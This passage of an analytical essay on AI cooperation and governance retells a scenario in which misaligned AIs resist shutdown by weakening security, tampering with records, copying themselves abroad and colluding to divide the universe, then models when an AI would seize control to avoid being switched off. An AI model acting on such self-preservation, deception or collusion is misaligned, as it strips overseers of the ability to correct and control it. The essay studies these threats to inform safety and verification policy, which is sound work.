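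In the story, a rival's model causes four deaths in a hospital, which turns the public against AI companies and leads to stricter oversight. OpenBrain's researchers then find evidence that Agent-4 is working against them. Agent-4 expects to be shut down, so it weakens OpenBrain's security to let Chinese hackers steal the model. China's leading system, Deep-1, is also misaligned. It joins forces with Agent-4 rather than reporting what it learns, and becomes the more capable Deep-2.

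The American government has Agent-4 and Elara-3, a rival company's system, test each other. Elara-3 is aligned, but Agent-4 has tampered with its own records and casts doubt on Elara-3's, so human experts can't be sure of the result. The president orders Agent-4's shutdown anyway. By then it has copied itself abroad, and it offers its services to dozens of governments that fear American dominance. More than a dozen accept, and it gains access to their weapons, while Deep-2 does the same in China.

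In December 2027 an Iranian drone attack on an American company's data centre brings the world close to war. Agent-4 and Deep-2 put their chance of taking over at only 10 per cent, and they expect it to fall as the United States improves Elara-3. They propose a deal in which Elara-3 can do as it likes with Earth and the three AIs divide the rest of the universe. Deep-2 gets 50 per cent, Agent-4 gets 25, and Elara-3 gets the remaining 25 on behalf of the United States and its allies.

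The three systems jointly design a fourth, Consensus-1, to enforce the agreement. Governments shut down about 90 per cent of the computing power used for AI until there are enough chips that can run only Consensus-1. The public knows of an arms control treaty, but only people at the highest levels of the American government learn that the AIs have divided up space.

The misaligned pair obtains 75 per cent of space despite having only a 10 per cent chance of winning a war. If space were all that mattered, the American side, with its 90 per cent chance of winning, should accept a quarter only if the harm it suffered from war were equivalent to losing at least 65 per cent of everything at stake. Risk aversion isn't enough to explain the deal. Even a party whose satisfaction grew only with the square root of its share would prefer a 90 per cent chance of getting everything to any guaranteed share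 below 81 per cent. The deal makes sense mainly because Elara-3 cares about the people who would die in a war, and because the humans it serves probably care more about Earth than about distant galaxies. The misaligned pair has neither concern, so it can demand more.

The timing resembles the sudden jump in the ten-year example. Agent-4 and Deep-2 are about to become much weaker than their opponent, which could later break any promise it made. Their own alliance holds because neither can seize power alone. A deal with the Americans would have no such protection, so they build an enforcer stronger than any of the parties.

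### Which steps carry the outcome?

Some of the story could change without affecting the ending. The hospital deaths, for instance, could have been a stock market crash. Other steps matter much more:

| Step | Grounds for it | If it went the other way |
|---|---|---|
| One company builds an aligned system | More companies means more attempts; the author is also more optimistic about alignment than his colleagues | People have no capable AI on their side |
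| Deep-1 sides with Agent-4 | Separately, both expect to end up powerless | China learns of the danger, and Agent-4 loses its main ally |
| The American government acts quickly | Job losses and deaths have alarmed the public | Agent-4 keeps running at OpenBrain |
| The deal holds | The author finds failure plausible too, and chose success largely because it was easier to model | The misaligned AIs attempt a takeover, and world war follows |
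| Consensus-1 keeps to the terms | Its designers are superhuman, though not entirely confident | Any party could lose its share, including people |

If each of these five steps had an 80 per cent chance of happening given the earlier ones, the ending would follow about a third of the time. The fourth step is the most suspect, because people may write about an outcome that is easy to model even if it is unlikely.

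The author first tried an ending without Consensus-1 and another in which Consensus-1 protected many nations' interests, but both had problems. He ended up close to the "slowdown" ending of *AI 2027*, from which he had borrowed the idea of a jointly built enforcer, and he isn't sure whether the similarity reflects something about the world or his own lack of imagination. In his comments, Kokotajlo finds the move from upheaval to a grand treaty a bit too fast and too optimistic, but says that similar things often happen in the tabletop exercises his team runs. The exercises are weak support because his team also designs them.

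A reader objected on the AI Futures Project's blog that Agent-4 and Deep-2 must prove their strength to get a deal, but also hide the weapons that make them strong. This is the problem of private information again. The two systems might reveal only part of their arsenal, but Elara-3 could then prepare against that part. The same reader asked why other states would trust a treaty in which the United States gives up an advantage for no visible reason.

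Another reader thought the story neglects the fight over chips, since a country falling behind might destroy the factories that make them. A third expected the human committee overseeing the AIs to end up approving decisions it couldn't check. In that case, the gradual loss of control would continue even if every party kept to the treaty.

A commenter on AI Futures Project's post doubted that the public would care about four deaths and guessed that it would take about 10,000. If the commenter is right, the third step in the table fails.

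The deal avoids a war, but it would hardly count as successful cooperation by the fuller definition given earlier, which requires that outsiders are not harmed and that people can still change course. Most governments sign without knowing the real terms. China's leaders later lose power after Deep-2 betrays them, and nobody can renegotiate how space was divided.

### Would AI systems check one another or combine?

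Many people hope that several powerful AI systems would restrain one another, as rival states sometimes do. Wu (2022) makes this case in a student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*. People survive under a single ruling AI only as long as it allows. If several AIs rule, one that tries to exterminate people may meet resistance from another that expects to lose out, for example because the first would take over the land and energy that people now use.

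Wu assumes that the systems have different goals and that none can destroy or control the others, but he doesn't assume that any of them cares about people. Under these assumptions, people are protected only while their survival happens to benefit one of the systems, and two systems could instead agree to divide what people own. An aligned system protects people more reliably because it does so even when it gains nothing.

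The scenario lists advantages on both sides of such a contest. Aligned systems can tell the truth, which is easier to defend under questioning than a lie, and they can draw on people's computing power. Misaligned systems can break laws, act without asking permission and attack wherever attack is easier than defence. Which side wins probably depends on how early people identify the aligned systems. In the story, the Americans' greater computing power eventually makes up for Elara-3's late start, but only after the world has nearly gone to war.

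Whether misaligned AI systems work together depends partly on what they could get otherwise. Suppose two equally strong systems consider a joint takeover that has a 50% chance of success and would give each of them half of everything. Each system's expected share is 25%, so either would do better to expose the plan if people could reliably offer it more than that. With ten systems and the same chance of success, each system's expected share is only 5%, so people could offer a system much less to expose the plan.

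One informant may also be enough to expose a secret. If each of ten systems would keep the secret with probability 0.9, independently of the others, all ten would keep it only 35 per cent of the time. But the systems may not be independent. If they are copies of one model, and so all keep quiet or all talk, the secret is safe 90 per cent of the time. If a few companies each run a million copies of one or two models, there may be only about ten separate decision-makers in total.

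It is most plausible that AI systems will check one another if they come from different developers, have roughly equal power, can't communicate in secret, and expect people to believe and reward a warning. A coalition is more plausible if all the systems fear being shut down and can rely on one another, and people can't tell a true accusation from a false one. Deep-1 and Agent-4 meet these conditions, since they bypass their monitors and merge so thoroughly that neither could easily betray the other.

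Evidence from real systems is still limited. The attack on Hugging Face showed that large groups of agents can take part in activity their developer never authorised. But those agents shared a developer and a task, so we can infer little from the attack about how rival systems with different goals would behave.

### Deals between people and AI systems

An AI system will give a warning in exchange for a reward only if it expects people to keep their promise. At present, people could promise it money or continued operation and then break the promise, and the AI would have no recourse. In 2024, the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argued that this makes conflict the default. In their model, people and a misaligned AI can each attack the other or leave it alone. People attack by shutting down or retraining the AI, and the AI attacks by disempowering people.

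Even if the AI would leave people alone, they have a reason to attack it, because they are safer without a powerful system whose goals clash with theirs. If the AI is going to attack, they have even more reason. The AI can reason the same way about people, so both attack, although both would prefer peace. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, like that of the restaurant assistants.

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems legal rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. An AI could then sell its work, keep the earnings and go to court if a customer didn't pay. Together, these small trades would give both sides something to lose. Suppose trade is worth 1 a month to each side, an attack brings a one-time gain of 5, and the relationship continues each month with probability *q*. Peace is worth 1/(1 − *q*), so it is at least as good as attacking when *q* is 0.8 or more. The argument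 concerns human safety and doesn't depend on whether AI systems have feelings.

AI systems would have to believe that their rights will last, but people who can grant rights can also repeal them. Governments can similarly seize foreign investors' property, but many respect it because they want more investment later. This gives some reason to think governments could also keep their promises to AI systems, at least while they needed the systems' work.

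A much stronger AI may have less reason to keep its side of the bargain, because if it can take everything, it loses little by ending trade with people. Trade can benefit even a party that is better at every task, by letting it concentrate on what it does best, but an AI may gain less from people's work than from taking the land and energy they use. With the rights, it might also stop needing people sooner, since an AI with property can buy computing power. People would then be giving up a source of power in exchange for peace, just as B does when it hands over data centres.

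The model is also deliberately simple, with one AI of moderate power, one player called humanity, a single round and no private information. Real people disagree, and a company or state might offer an AI system better terms for helping it against its rivals. An AI might also break the law for one group while trading peacefully with another.

### When would an AI system choose to fight?

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) calculates when a misaligned AI would gain by seizing control. The AI earns 1 in each period that it runs, and people shut it down with probability *p* per period. It values each period's reward at a fraction γ of the one before. Cooperating forever is worth 1/(1 − γ(1 − *p*)). If the AI seizes control, it loses one period's reward and a further amount *C*, but removes the risk of shutdown, so seizing control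 is worth γ/(1 − γ) − *C*. The AI seizes control if this is worth more than cooperating.

Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds. It is easy to relax this by supposing that an AI that fails pays the cost and gets nothing afterwards. For a patient AI with γ = 0.99, the results are:

| Chance of shutdown per period | Value of cooperating | Highest cost worth paying for a certain takeover | Lowest chance of success worth trying, at a cost of 1 |
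|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 97 | 3% |
| 1% | 50 | 49 | 52% |
| 0.1% | 91 | 8 | 93% |
| 0 | 100 | Not worth it even if free | None |

The first row may explain why Agent-4 and Deep-2 could plausibly threaten war with only a 10 per cent chance of winning. They expected to lose nearly everything if they did nothing. Impatient systems are less dangerous. With γ = 0.5, for example, the AI wouldn't give up anything for a takeover even if it faced a 50 per cent chance of shutdown in every period.

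The same arithmetic gives a rough test of Salib and Goldstein's remedy. Suppose a takeover is certain to succeed, but uses up 1 unit of the AI's reward and ends all trade with people. If the AI faces a 1 per cent chance of shutdown, trade would have to raise its reward by about 95 per cent to make peace the better choice, but with a 0.1 per cent chance, 8 per cent would be enough. Contracts therefore work far better alongside a believable promise of continued operation than on their own.

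Saklakov also argues that if the AI loses nothing by fighting, no peaceful equilibrium is stable, because people who understand its incentives will try to shut it down first. If the AI would lose something by fighting, peace can be an equilibrium, though fear on either side can still lead to conflict. This case is closer to the Stag Hunt than to Salib and Goldstein's dilemma, and reassurance can help.

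But in this argument, the chance of shutdown stays fixed even when people trust the AI. If trusting it meant never shutting it down, *p* would be zero, and by the last row of the table the AI would have no reason to fight. Much of the pessimistic result therefore depends on people being unable or unwilling to promise never to shut the AI down. They might have good reasons to refuse, since the off-switch also protects them against mistakes and against an AI whose goals change. An aligned AI would accept a shutdown without that promise, but Saklakov warns that it may be too hard to check a complex system's incentives exactly. People might then have to negotiate without knowing whether the AI was aligned.

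Saklakov conjectures that, among several AI systems, a single one with nothing to lose by seizing power could destabilise all the rest. The rival systems Wu describes might instead unite against it. Neither Saklakov nor Wu has a model that settles the question, and the answer probably depends on whether the other systems can stop the attacker before it grows too strong.

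## What would let cooperation hold?

If they had reason to believe each other's promises, powerful AI systems could avoid a war, and two booking assistants could avoid filling every restaurant in town. Assistants that meet often can rely on reputation. Those that have never met may need a binding program or contract, and governments need some way to find out what is happening in each other's data centres.

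### The price of a new name

The restaurant assistants had a reason to hold back because they might meet again. The Claude agents in Vallinder and Hughes's experiment dealt with strangers, but they could rely on a shared record. In both cases, cooperation depends on the other agents recognising a cheat when it returns.

An owner can rename an AI agent in seconds. If every new name starts with a clean record, an assistant can book everywhere for 1.5 points, change its name and do the same the next evening, while an honest assistant gets 1 point an evening. A market can discourage this by requiring a deposit for each new name or giving it worse terms for a trial period. Suppose this takes *F* points from an assistant that changes its name, and the probability of another evening is *q*. Cheating gains half a point now and loses *F* points with probability *q*, so honesty does at least as well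 if *F* is at least 0.5/*q*.

But honest newcomers have to give up points too. At *q* = 0.9 they give up 0.56 points, which hardly matters to an assistant that can expect to earn 10 points over ten evenings. At *q* = 0.5 they give up 1 point and can expect to earn only 2. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick described this burden on newcomers in 2001, for strangers trading online under names that were easy to replace.

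An AI agent's track record can be misleading because agents can be copied or replaced. A thousand copies under one name build up a record quickly, but that record is little help in predicting how a copy with different instructions will behave. If each copy has its own name, the copies can inflate their records by praising one another. An owner can also replace the model behind a name overnight, so that the record describes a model no longer in use.

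It seems safer to attach the record to an agent's principal, the person or company it acts for, because a principal is harder to copy than an agent. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan and colleagues, 2025) proposes identity systems that link the two, so that others know whom to complain to. A principal can still hide behind a shell company, and a system that identifies every agent's principal also makes it easier to spy on people.

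Once an owner is known, the law can deter cheating with penalties. If overbooking gains half a point and a restaurant catches one case in five, the owner has to lose at least 2.5 points for each case caught. Penalties fail when the owner can't pay them, or when no single owner caused the harm, as with the grocers whose systems all hoarded flour. The law is also slow. Trivedi and colleagues note that developers can change an AI system's behaviour in days, while legislation takes months or years. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general called the July attack on Hugging Face one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". OpenAI will probably have replaced the models involved long before the court rules.

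### Programs that read each other

Two assistants that will never meet again have no reputation to protect. In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed that they can still cooperate if each player hands in a program that reads the other's text before choosing. Suppose both diners hand in this program:

- If the other program's text is identical to mine, book one table.
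- Otherwise, book everywhere.

The texts match, so both diners get 1. A diner who hands in anything else faces a program that books everywhere, and can get at most 0. Neither gains by switching, so cooperation is an equilibrium even though the game is played only once. (If both hand in a program that always books everywhere, that is an equilibrium too.)

The program cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, so one extra space in the text is enough to make both sides book everywhere. Two companies that separately wrote programs with the same purpose would almost certainly fail to cooperate, because the programs check only whether their text matches.

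Mihaly Barasz, Paul Christiano and colleagues repaired this in 2014 with a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can find a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate even though each one's choice depends on the other's, and their texts can be completely different. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic, a statement *S* has a proof if we can prove "if *S* has a proof, then *S* is true". Let *S* be "both FairBots cooperate". If *S* had a proof, each FairBot would find it and cooperate, so *S* would be true. This meets the theorem's condition, so *S* has a proof, and both FairBots cooperate once they find it.

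Searching for proofs can take impossibly long. In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that needs less computation. It usually simulates the other program and copies its choice, but with a small probability ε it cooperates without simulating anything. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on. Every layer has a chance ε of ending the chain, so with ε = 0.05 the chain is about 20 layers long on average. A program that always books everywhere gets 1.5 against Oesterheld's program in 5 per cent of cases and nothing otherwise, for an average of 0.075, compared with the 1 it would get by cooperating.

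Neither repair helps if the program a player shows isn't the program it runs. Language models are also much harder to reason about than these short programs, because their behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody can read like text. And a program that others can read reveals its owner's secrets. If Tom's assistant had been able to read Maria's, it would have asked for £6,000. They would have made a deal, but Tom would have got all the gain.

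### Peers and mediators

Agents can also change one another's incentives directly. In the public goods game described earlier, a player who contributes a pound loses 50p, and each of the three others gains 50p. If each of the others pays the contributor 20p, the contributor comes out 10p ahead and they each keep 30p. None of them gains by refusing, because the remaining 40p wouldn't be enough to persuade the contributor. But a player who pays alone has to offer at least 50p, which is all it would gain from the contribution. So "everyone pays" and "nobody pays" are both equilibria. The option to pay has turned a Prisoner's Dilemma into something like a Stag Hunt, which is progress because talking helps in a Stag Hunt.

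A mediator can get the two diners to cooperate, as the matching programs did, without anyone reading code. If both diners let the mediator book for them, it books one table for each. If only one does, it books everywhere for that diner. A diner who stays out while the other signs up gets a payoff of at most 0, so both have reason to sign up. But they have to trust the mediator, so a booking company that sells priority to restaurants would be a poor choice.

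AI can also mediate between people. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind published tests of a system called the Habermas Machine. Small groups of people in Britain wrote down their views on political questions, and the system drafted a statement for each group, then revised it after the members criticised it. The trials included 5,734 people. Participants preferred the system's statements to a human mediator's 56 per cent of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. The human mediators were fellow participants rather than professionals, and nobody had anything to gain by misreporting their views. The trials are therefore good evidence that AI can help people find wording they agree on, but weak evidence about negotiations over money or weapons.

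Even a well-designed institution needs people to accept it. Trivedi and colleagues argue that an institution coordinates people only while they see it as legitimate. Once they don't, they resist it, get around it or leave. An AI mediator that found good compromises but shut people out of the decision might work for a while, then suddenly lose everyone's cooperation.

### What can inspectors see?

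Verification deals with hidden cheating. A company that can race in secret has less reason to keep to an agreed pace, and a government that can't see its rival's progress may assume the worst. What outsiders can observe varies a lot:

| | How to observe it | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Sales records, controls built into the chips | Smuggled chips, and what a legal chip is computing |
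| Data centres | Satellite images, electricity use | Small sites, and the purpose of the work |
| Training runs | Company logs, saved copies of the model | Runs on undeclared chips, and better algorithms |
| Internal models | Evaluators who work inside the company | Anything off limits, and behaviour that the tests don't bring out |

Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that AI chips should occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training, so that inspectors could check a company's account of what it did. Inspectors could check a random sample of chips. If 1 per cent of the declared chips were working on a forbidden run, and checks always recognised such chips, 300 random checks would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. But checking declared chips wouldn't uncover a secret data centre. Tracking chips from the factory onwards is meant to help find such sites, and it gets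 harder the longer chips circulate unrecorded.

The parties also have to agree on what to measure. According to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), companies' own rules required new safety tests once "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) had grown by a factor of two at OpenAI, four at Anthropic and six at Google DeepMind. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that any government-run AGI project set up a separate team to develop verification technology, including controls built into chips, and work with other countries on standards. These tools will take time to build, so a government that waits for a crisis to start will have to negotiate without them.

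Inspection can expose secrets unrelated to cheating. Developers also sometimes learn the test questions and train their models to pass. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes progress on keeping the questions secret. Researchers at Google DeepMind report a method by which "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". In one confidential biosecurity test, the secure part of the computation took just over a minute.

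Checking how AI agents behave can take a lot of work even when computation is cheap. Three outside researchers investigated the attack on Hugging Face and had six days on site at OpenAI. There was so much material that they left a lot of the analysis to AI agents, which they described in their report as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Tests of groups of agents are also less developed than tests of single models. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the Stanford researcher Anka Reuel calls the situation "a mess" and explains that results become more variable as evaluators move from testing a model to testing a system and then many agents.

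Arms control between states suggests how much inspection matters. The 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles let American and Soviet inspectors watch the gates of a missile factory in each other's country, and both countries destroyed the missiles it covered. The 1972 convention against biological weapons had no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. AI is probably somewhere between the two in how easily it can be inspected, because a large data centre is as hard to hide as a missile factory, while a better algorithm is easier to hide than a laboratory.

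### Threatening the data centres

Inspectors can report a violation, but someone has to respond. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that states will sabotage a rival's bid to dominate the world through AI. They can start with covert cyberattacks and, if necessary, bomb data centres. The paper calls this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. To keep it stable, the paper recommends that states make clear in advance what they would attack, and that they build data centres away from cities. Fudenberg and Koh mention both this paper and the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026) as outlines of how such threats could sustain cooperation between the United States and China.

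This could work in the ten-year example from the previous section, where B attacked to stop A's new model and war left A with 5 units and B with 3. Suppose B can see whether A starts work on the model, and says it will attack only if A does. If A holds off, the two can divide the ten years' output 6 to 4. Both get more than they would from war, and A needn't promise anything about how it would use the model, because A never builds it.

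B's threat has to be believable. If A finishes the model, B can expect at most 1 unit, so B does better by attacking, which yields 3. But suppose A might answer an attack on its data centres with missiles, and B counts this risk as a further loss of more than 2 units. B would then rather let A finish, and if A knows this, it won't believe the threat. Between nuclear powers, the extra loss could easily be that large. The critics' main argument is that either the risk of escalation makes the threat unbelievable, or a government carries it out and may start the war it was trying to prevent.

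Critics also point out that nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack that everyone can see, while this version requires a government to strike first, based on intelligence about a training run. Suppose a rival cheats in one year out of ten, and the intelligence services detect 90 per cent of violations but also raise a false alarm in 5 per cent of honest years. Over a hundred years, they would raise 9 true alarms and 4.5 false ones. If the government struck at every alarm, a third of its strikes would hit a country that had kept its word.

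A successful strike may not end the project either. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and many historians think this drove Iraq into a larger, secret weapons programme. A government could respond similarly to a strike on its AI project by spreading training over many hidden sites, which would also make verification harder. The threat does most good if it is never carried out and both sides can see clearly what would trigger a strike. But two governments that could see this clearly would already have most of what they need for an ordinary treaty.

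### What companies agreed in 2026

In 2026 more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI. In September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower progress so that safety research could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon supported him. This may have changed what each company expects of the others, which matters in a Stag Hunt. But although the four men favoured a joint slowdown, no company committed to a particular speed.

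Anthropic didn't slow down on its own either, so Amodei's appeal hadn't yet changed his own company's pace. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports METR's estimate that the company's progress had roughly doubled in speed, based on about 11 weeks of data starting in mid-August. Amodei published his appeal during those weeks. This doesn't show that he broke a promise, since he had asked the whole industry to slow down, and a company that slows down alone may only fall behind.

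METR's study comes closest so far to what a pacing agreement would need, because outsiders measured the speed of progress inside a company. But Anthropic redacted parts of the report, and rivals learned the result some weeks after the data ended. One of Anthropic's co-founders said the work was separate from the embedded evaluators the company had promised in September.

Those evaluators have now started work. In Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, the company said that it had begun to give a team from METR access like an employee's. OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms differ a great deal, as is clear from Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and from two of the evaluators' own announcements,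 Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*:

| | People and time | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | About the same as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | No veto; METR can publicly dispute redactions |
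| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems | Two reports; OpenAI may ask for confidential details to come out |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models and selected internal tests | Nothing about models that only OpenAI uses |

Altman had pledged to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access, but Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to that. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the projects but argues that they fall short of the pledge and that none of the four checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves the evaluators' staff and chooses which employees they can talk to. (The magazine's parent company is suing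 OpenAI over copyright.) However, Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Apollo Research can explain in public what it could not examine.

For a rival deciding whether to slow down, though, the main problem is that none of OpenAI's four projects, as announced, would show whether OpenAI had sped up. The projects deal with alignment and safeguards, and might show that a model is dangerous.

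Evaluators also depend on the companies they evaluate, at least for access. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. Employees may also be afraid to help evaluators. In the autumn, OpenAI fired three people for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were fired over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Either way, the firings may make other employees hesitate to tell an evaluator about a hidden training run.

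The White House accord of 29 September commits companies to less than Amodei asked for. The heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, pledged to monitor what their systems can do and to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. They didn't pledge to slow down, and a company that breaks the accord faces no legal penalty. The accord may work out much like the voluntary commitments that seven companies made to the White House in July 2023. A year after those, MIT Technology Review's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What’s changed?* (2024) found more testing for flaws and more watermarks on AI-generated content, but no meaningful transparency or accountability. One expert it consulted doubted whether the commitments had caused even the improvements. The new accord has already had some effect, since OpenAI cites it as a reason for its assessments,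 but it gives companies little reason to act against their own interests.

### What governments agreed

Also in September, the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses "super intelligence" in place of "AI". The quoted passages don't mention inspections or limits on development.

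The incident channel could still be valuable. In RAND's exercise about a cyberattack by rogue AI agents, the danger was that players would blame another country. A government that has lost control of an AI system gains by warning the other side in time to prevent retaliation. The channel needs no inspectors, but it needs some trust, because a government that attacked on purpose could also claim that its AI had escaped.

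Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should start without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But the agreement appears in no written statement from the talks, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes, and neither side has explained how it would check that the other is complying. The agreement as described would be met even if that person approved whatever the machine recommended. The United States had also tightened its limits on China's access to AI chips on 16 November, a few days before Bessent spoke. Rivals can agree on one danger while competing over everything else, but that competition gives China little reason to let American inspectors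 count its chips.

Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists the aims Bessent described before the talks: preventing misunderstandings, sharing good practice in testing advanced models, keeping human judgment in control and alerting each other to serious incidents. If the talks succeed, each government will know more about how the other tests its models, but neither will be able to verify how fast the other is developing them.

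### Would pacing protect the largest companies?

Critics of pacing suspect the companies' motives. Fudenberg and Koh cite warnings from 2026 that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits. There are good grounds for this suspicion. If every developer had to pay $50 million a year for evaluators, that would take 0.1% of revenue from a company with $50 billion and half from a start-up with $100 million. Rules against releasing models that anyone can download would remove some of the leaders' cheapest competition. An agreement between rivals to hold back better products is also close to what competition law exists to prevent, and to customers it could look just like the pricing software at German petrol stations.

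Even if the objection is right, the danger may still be real, because established firms can profit from a rule that also prevents a disaster, as licensed pharmacies do. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing plan, the leader waits while the firm behind catches up, so the plan does little to protect the leader. But their model has only two firms and no new entrants, so it can't be used to answer critics who worry about a third firm.

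The design of the rules matters more than the motives of whoever proposes them. Limits that apply only to the most capable models would not affect most start-ups, and public funding for evaluators would remove the fixed cost of evaluation. A government could supervise the agreement and allow companies to coordinate only on safety. Leading firms hoping for protection from competition would dislike these rules, because they would have to slow down the most.

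## How can scenarios guide the choice of safety work?

Better verification tools, evaluators with real access and alignment research all take money and skilled people, and funders and governments can't pay for everything at once. They can use scenarios to choose in three ways. They can give each scenario a probability and pick the work with the best average result. They can do without probabilities and pick work that does tolerably well in every scenario. Or they can identify the uncertainty that matters most to the choice and try to reduce it first.

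### A choice between three programmes

Suppose a funder can pay for only one programme. The candidates are research on aligning single AI systems, tools for verifying agreements, and tests of how AI agents behave in groups. The funder considers three scenarios: one misaligned system tries to seize control, rival developers race, or people gradually lose influence. These invented scores, out of 10, represent how much good each programme would do in each scenario:

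| | One misaligned system | Race | Gradual loss of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alignment of single systems** | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| **Verification** | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| **Multi-agent testing** | 2 | 4 | 7 |

If the scenarios are equally likely, verification averages 5 and the other two programmes average 4.3 each. If the first scenario instead has probability *p* and the other two are equally likely, alignment's expected score is 8*p* + 2.5(1 − *p*), or 2.5 + 5.5*p*, and verification's is 4*p* + 5.5(1 − *p*), or 5.5 − 1.5*p*. Alignment has the higher expected score when *p* is above 3/7, or about 43 per cent.

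Two funders could therefore accept every score in the table and still choose differently, because one puts *p* at 30 per cent and the other at 60. Debating whether verification tools work would not resolve their disagreement. The split of the remaining probability between a race and gradual loss of influence matters less to the case for alignment, which scores highest once *p* passes a threshold between 39 and 50 per cent, depending on the split. The split matters much more for multi-agent testing, which scores highest if gradual loss has a probability of 60 per cent and the other scenarios 20 per cent each.

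Other funders may agree on the probabilities but dispute a score. Carl Shulman expected governments with truthful AI advisers to act in time. Someone who thinks such advice would also work in a race might raise alignment's score in that scenario from 3 to 6, and alignment would then rank first even if the scenarios were equally likely.

### Doing tolerably well in every scenario

A funder who can't defend any probabilities can compare regrets. Regret is the difference between what a programme scores in a scenario and what the best programme would have scored there:

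| | One misaligned system | Race | Gradual loss of influence | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Alignment of single systems** | 0 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| **Verification** | 4 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| **Multi-agent testing** | 6 | 3 | 0 | 6 |

Verification has the smallest worst-case regret. Choosing by worst-case regret gives a far-fetched scenario as much influence as a likely one, so the choice is only as sensible as the list of scenarios.

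The result is also unexpectedly sensitive to verification's score against a single misaligned system. If that score were below 3, verification's worst-case regret would exceed 5, and alignment would have the smallest. In a race, verification could score 0 and its worst-case regret would still be 4, because the best alternative there scores only 4. A critic of verification would therefore do better to question how much inspectors could do about one misaligned system than how much they could do in a race.

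Most funders can divide their money. If benefits rise in proportion to spending, giving each programme a third reduces the worst-case regret to 3.3. The best division gives a little under half to alignment, about a third to multi-agent testing and a fifth to verification, which reduces the worst-case regret to 2.9. Verification gets the smallest share, even though it is the safest single choice, because each of the other two programmes does well in the scenarios where the other does worst.

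Robust decision making applies this kind of reasoning to hundreds or thousands of scenarios. Lempert and Popper began developing it at RAND in the early 1990s, while working on climate change and the shift of eastern European economies from communism to markets. Analysts who use it look for actions that do reasonably well compared with the alternatives, whatever happens. They start from a plan and run a computer model of it under many sets of assumptions. Then they find out what the failures have in common, improve the plan and run the model again.

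*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes a Californian water agency whose 2005 plan had ignored climate change. In 120 of 200 modelled futures, the plan cost at least 20 per cent more than the best estimate. The model had six uncertain factors, but costs were high only when three problems occurred together: less rain, less of it soaking into the ground, and larger climate effects on imported water than expected. Keeping the same plan but checking it every five years, and correcting it if a shortage was developing, reduced the number of high-cost futures to about 30. The agency also chose to expand water recycling and storage early, which reduced the number to 25.

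Their other case is closer to AI governance, because a major uncertainty was how people would behave. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers stopped covering commercial buildings against terrorism, and Congress guaranteed to help with very large losses. In 2007 Congress had to decide whether to renew the guarantee. Two government bodies assumed that a future Congress would give uninsured owners nothing after an attack, and estimated that renewal would cost taxpayers money. RAND's analysts tried every level of compensation from 0 to 100 per cent and varied 16 other factors. In their analysis, renewal saved taxpayers money over a very wide range of assumptions, and the two bodies would have reached the opposite conclusion if they had assumed almost any level of compensation above zero. Congress renewed the guarantee.

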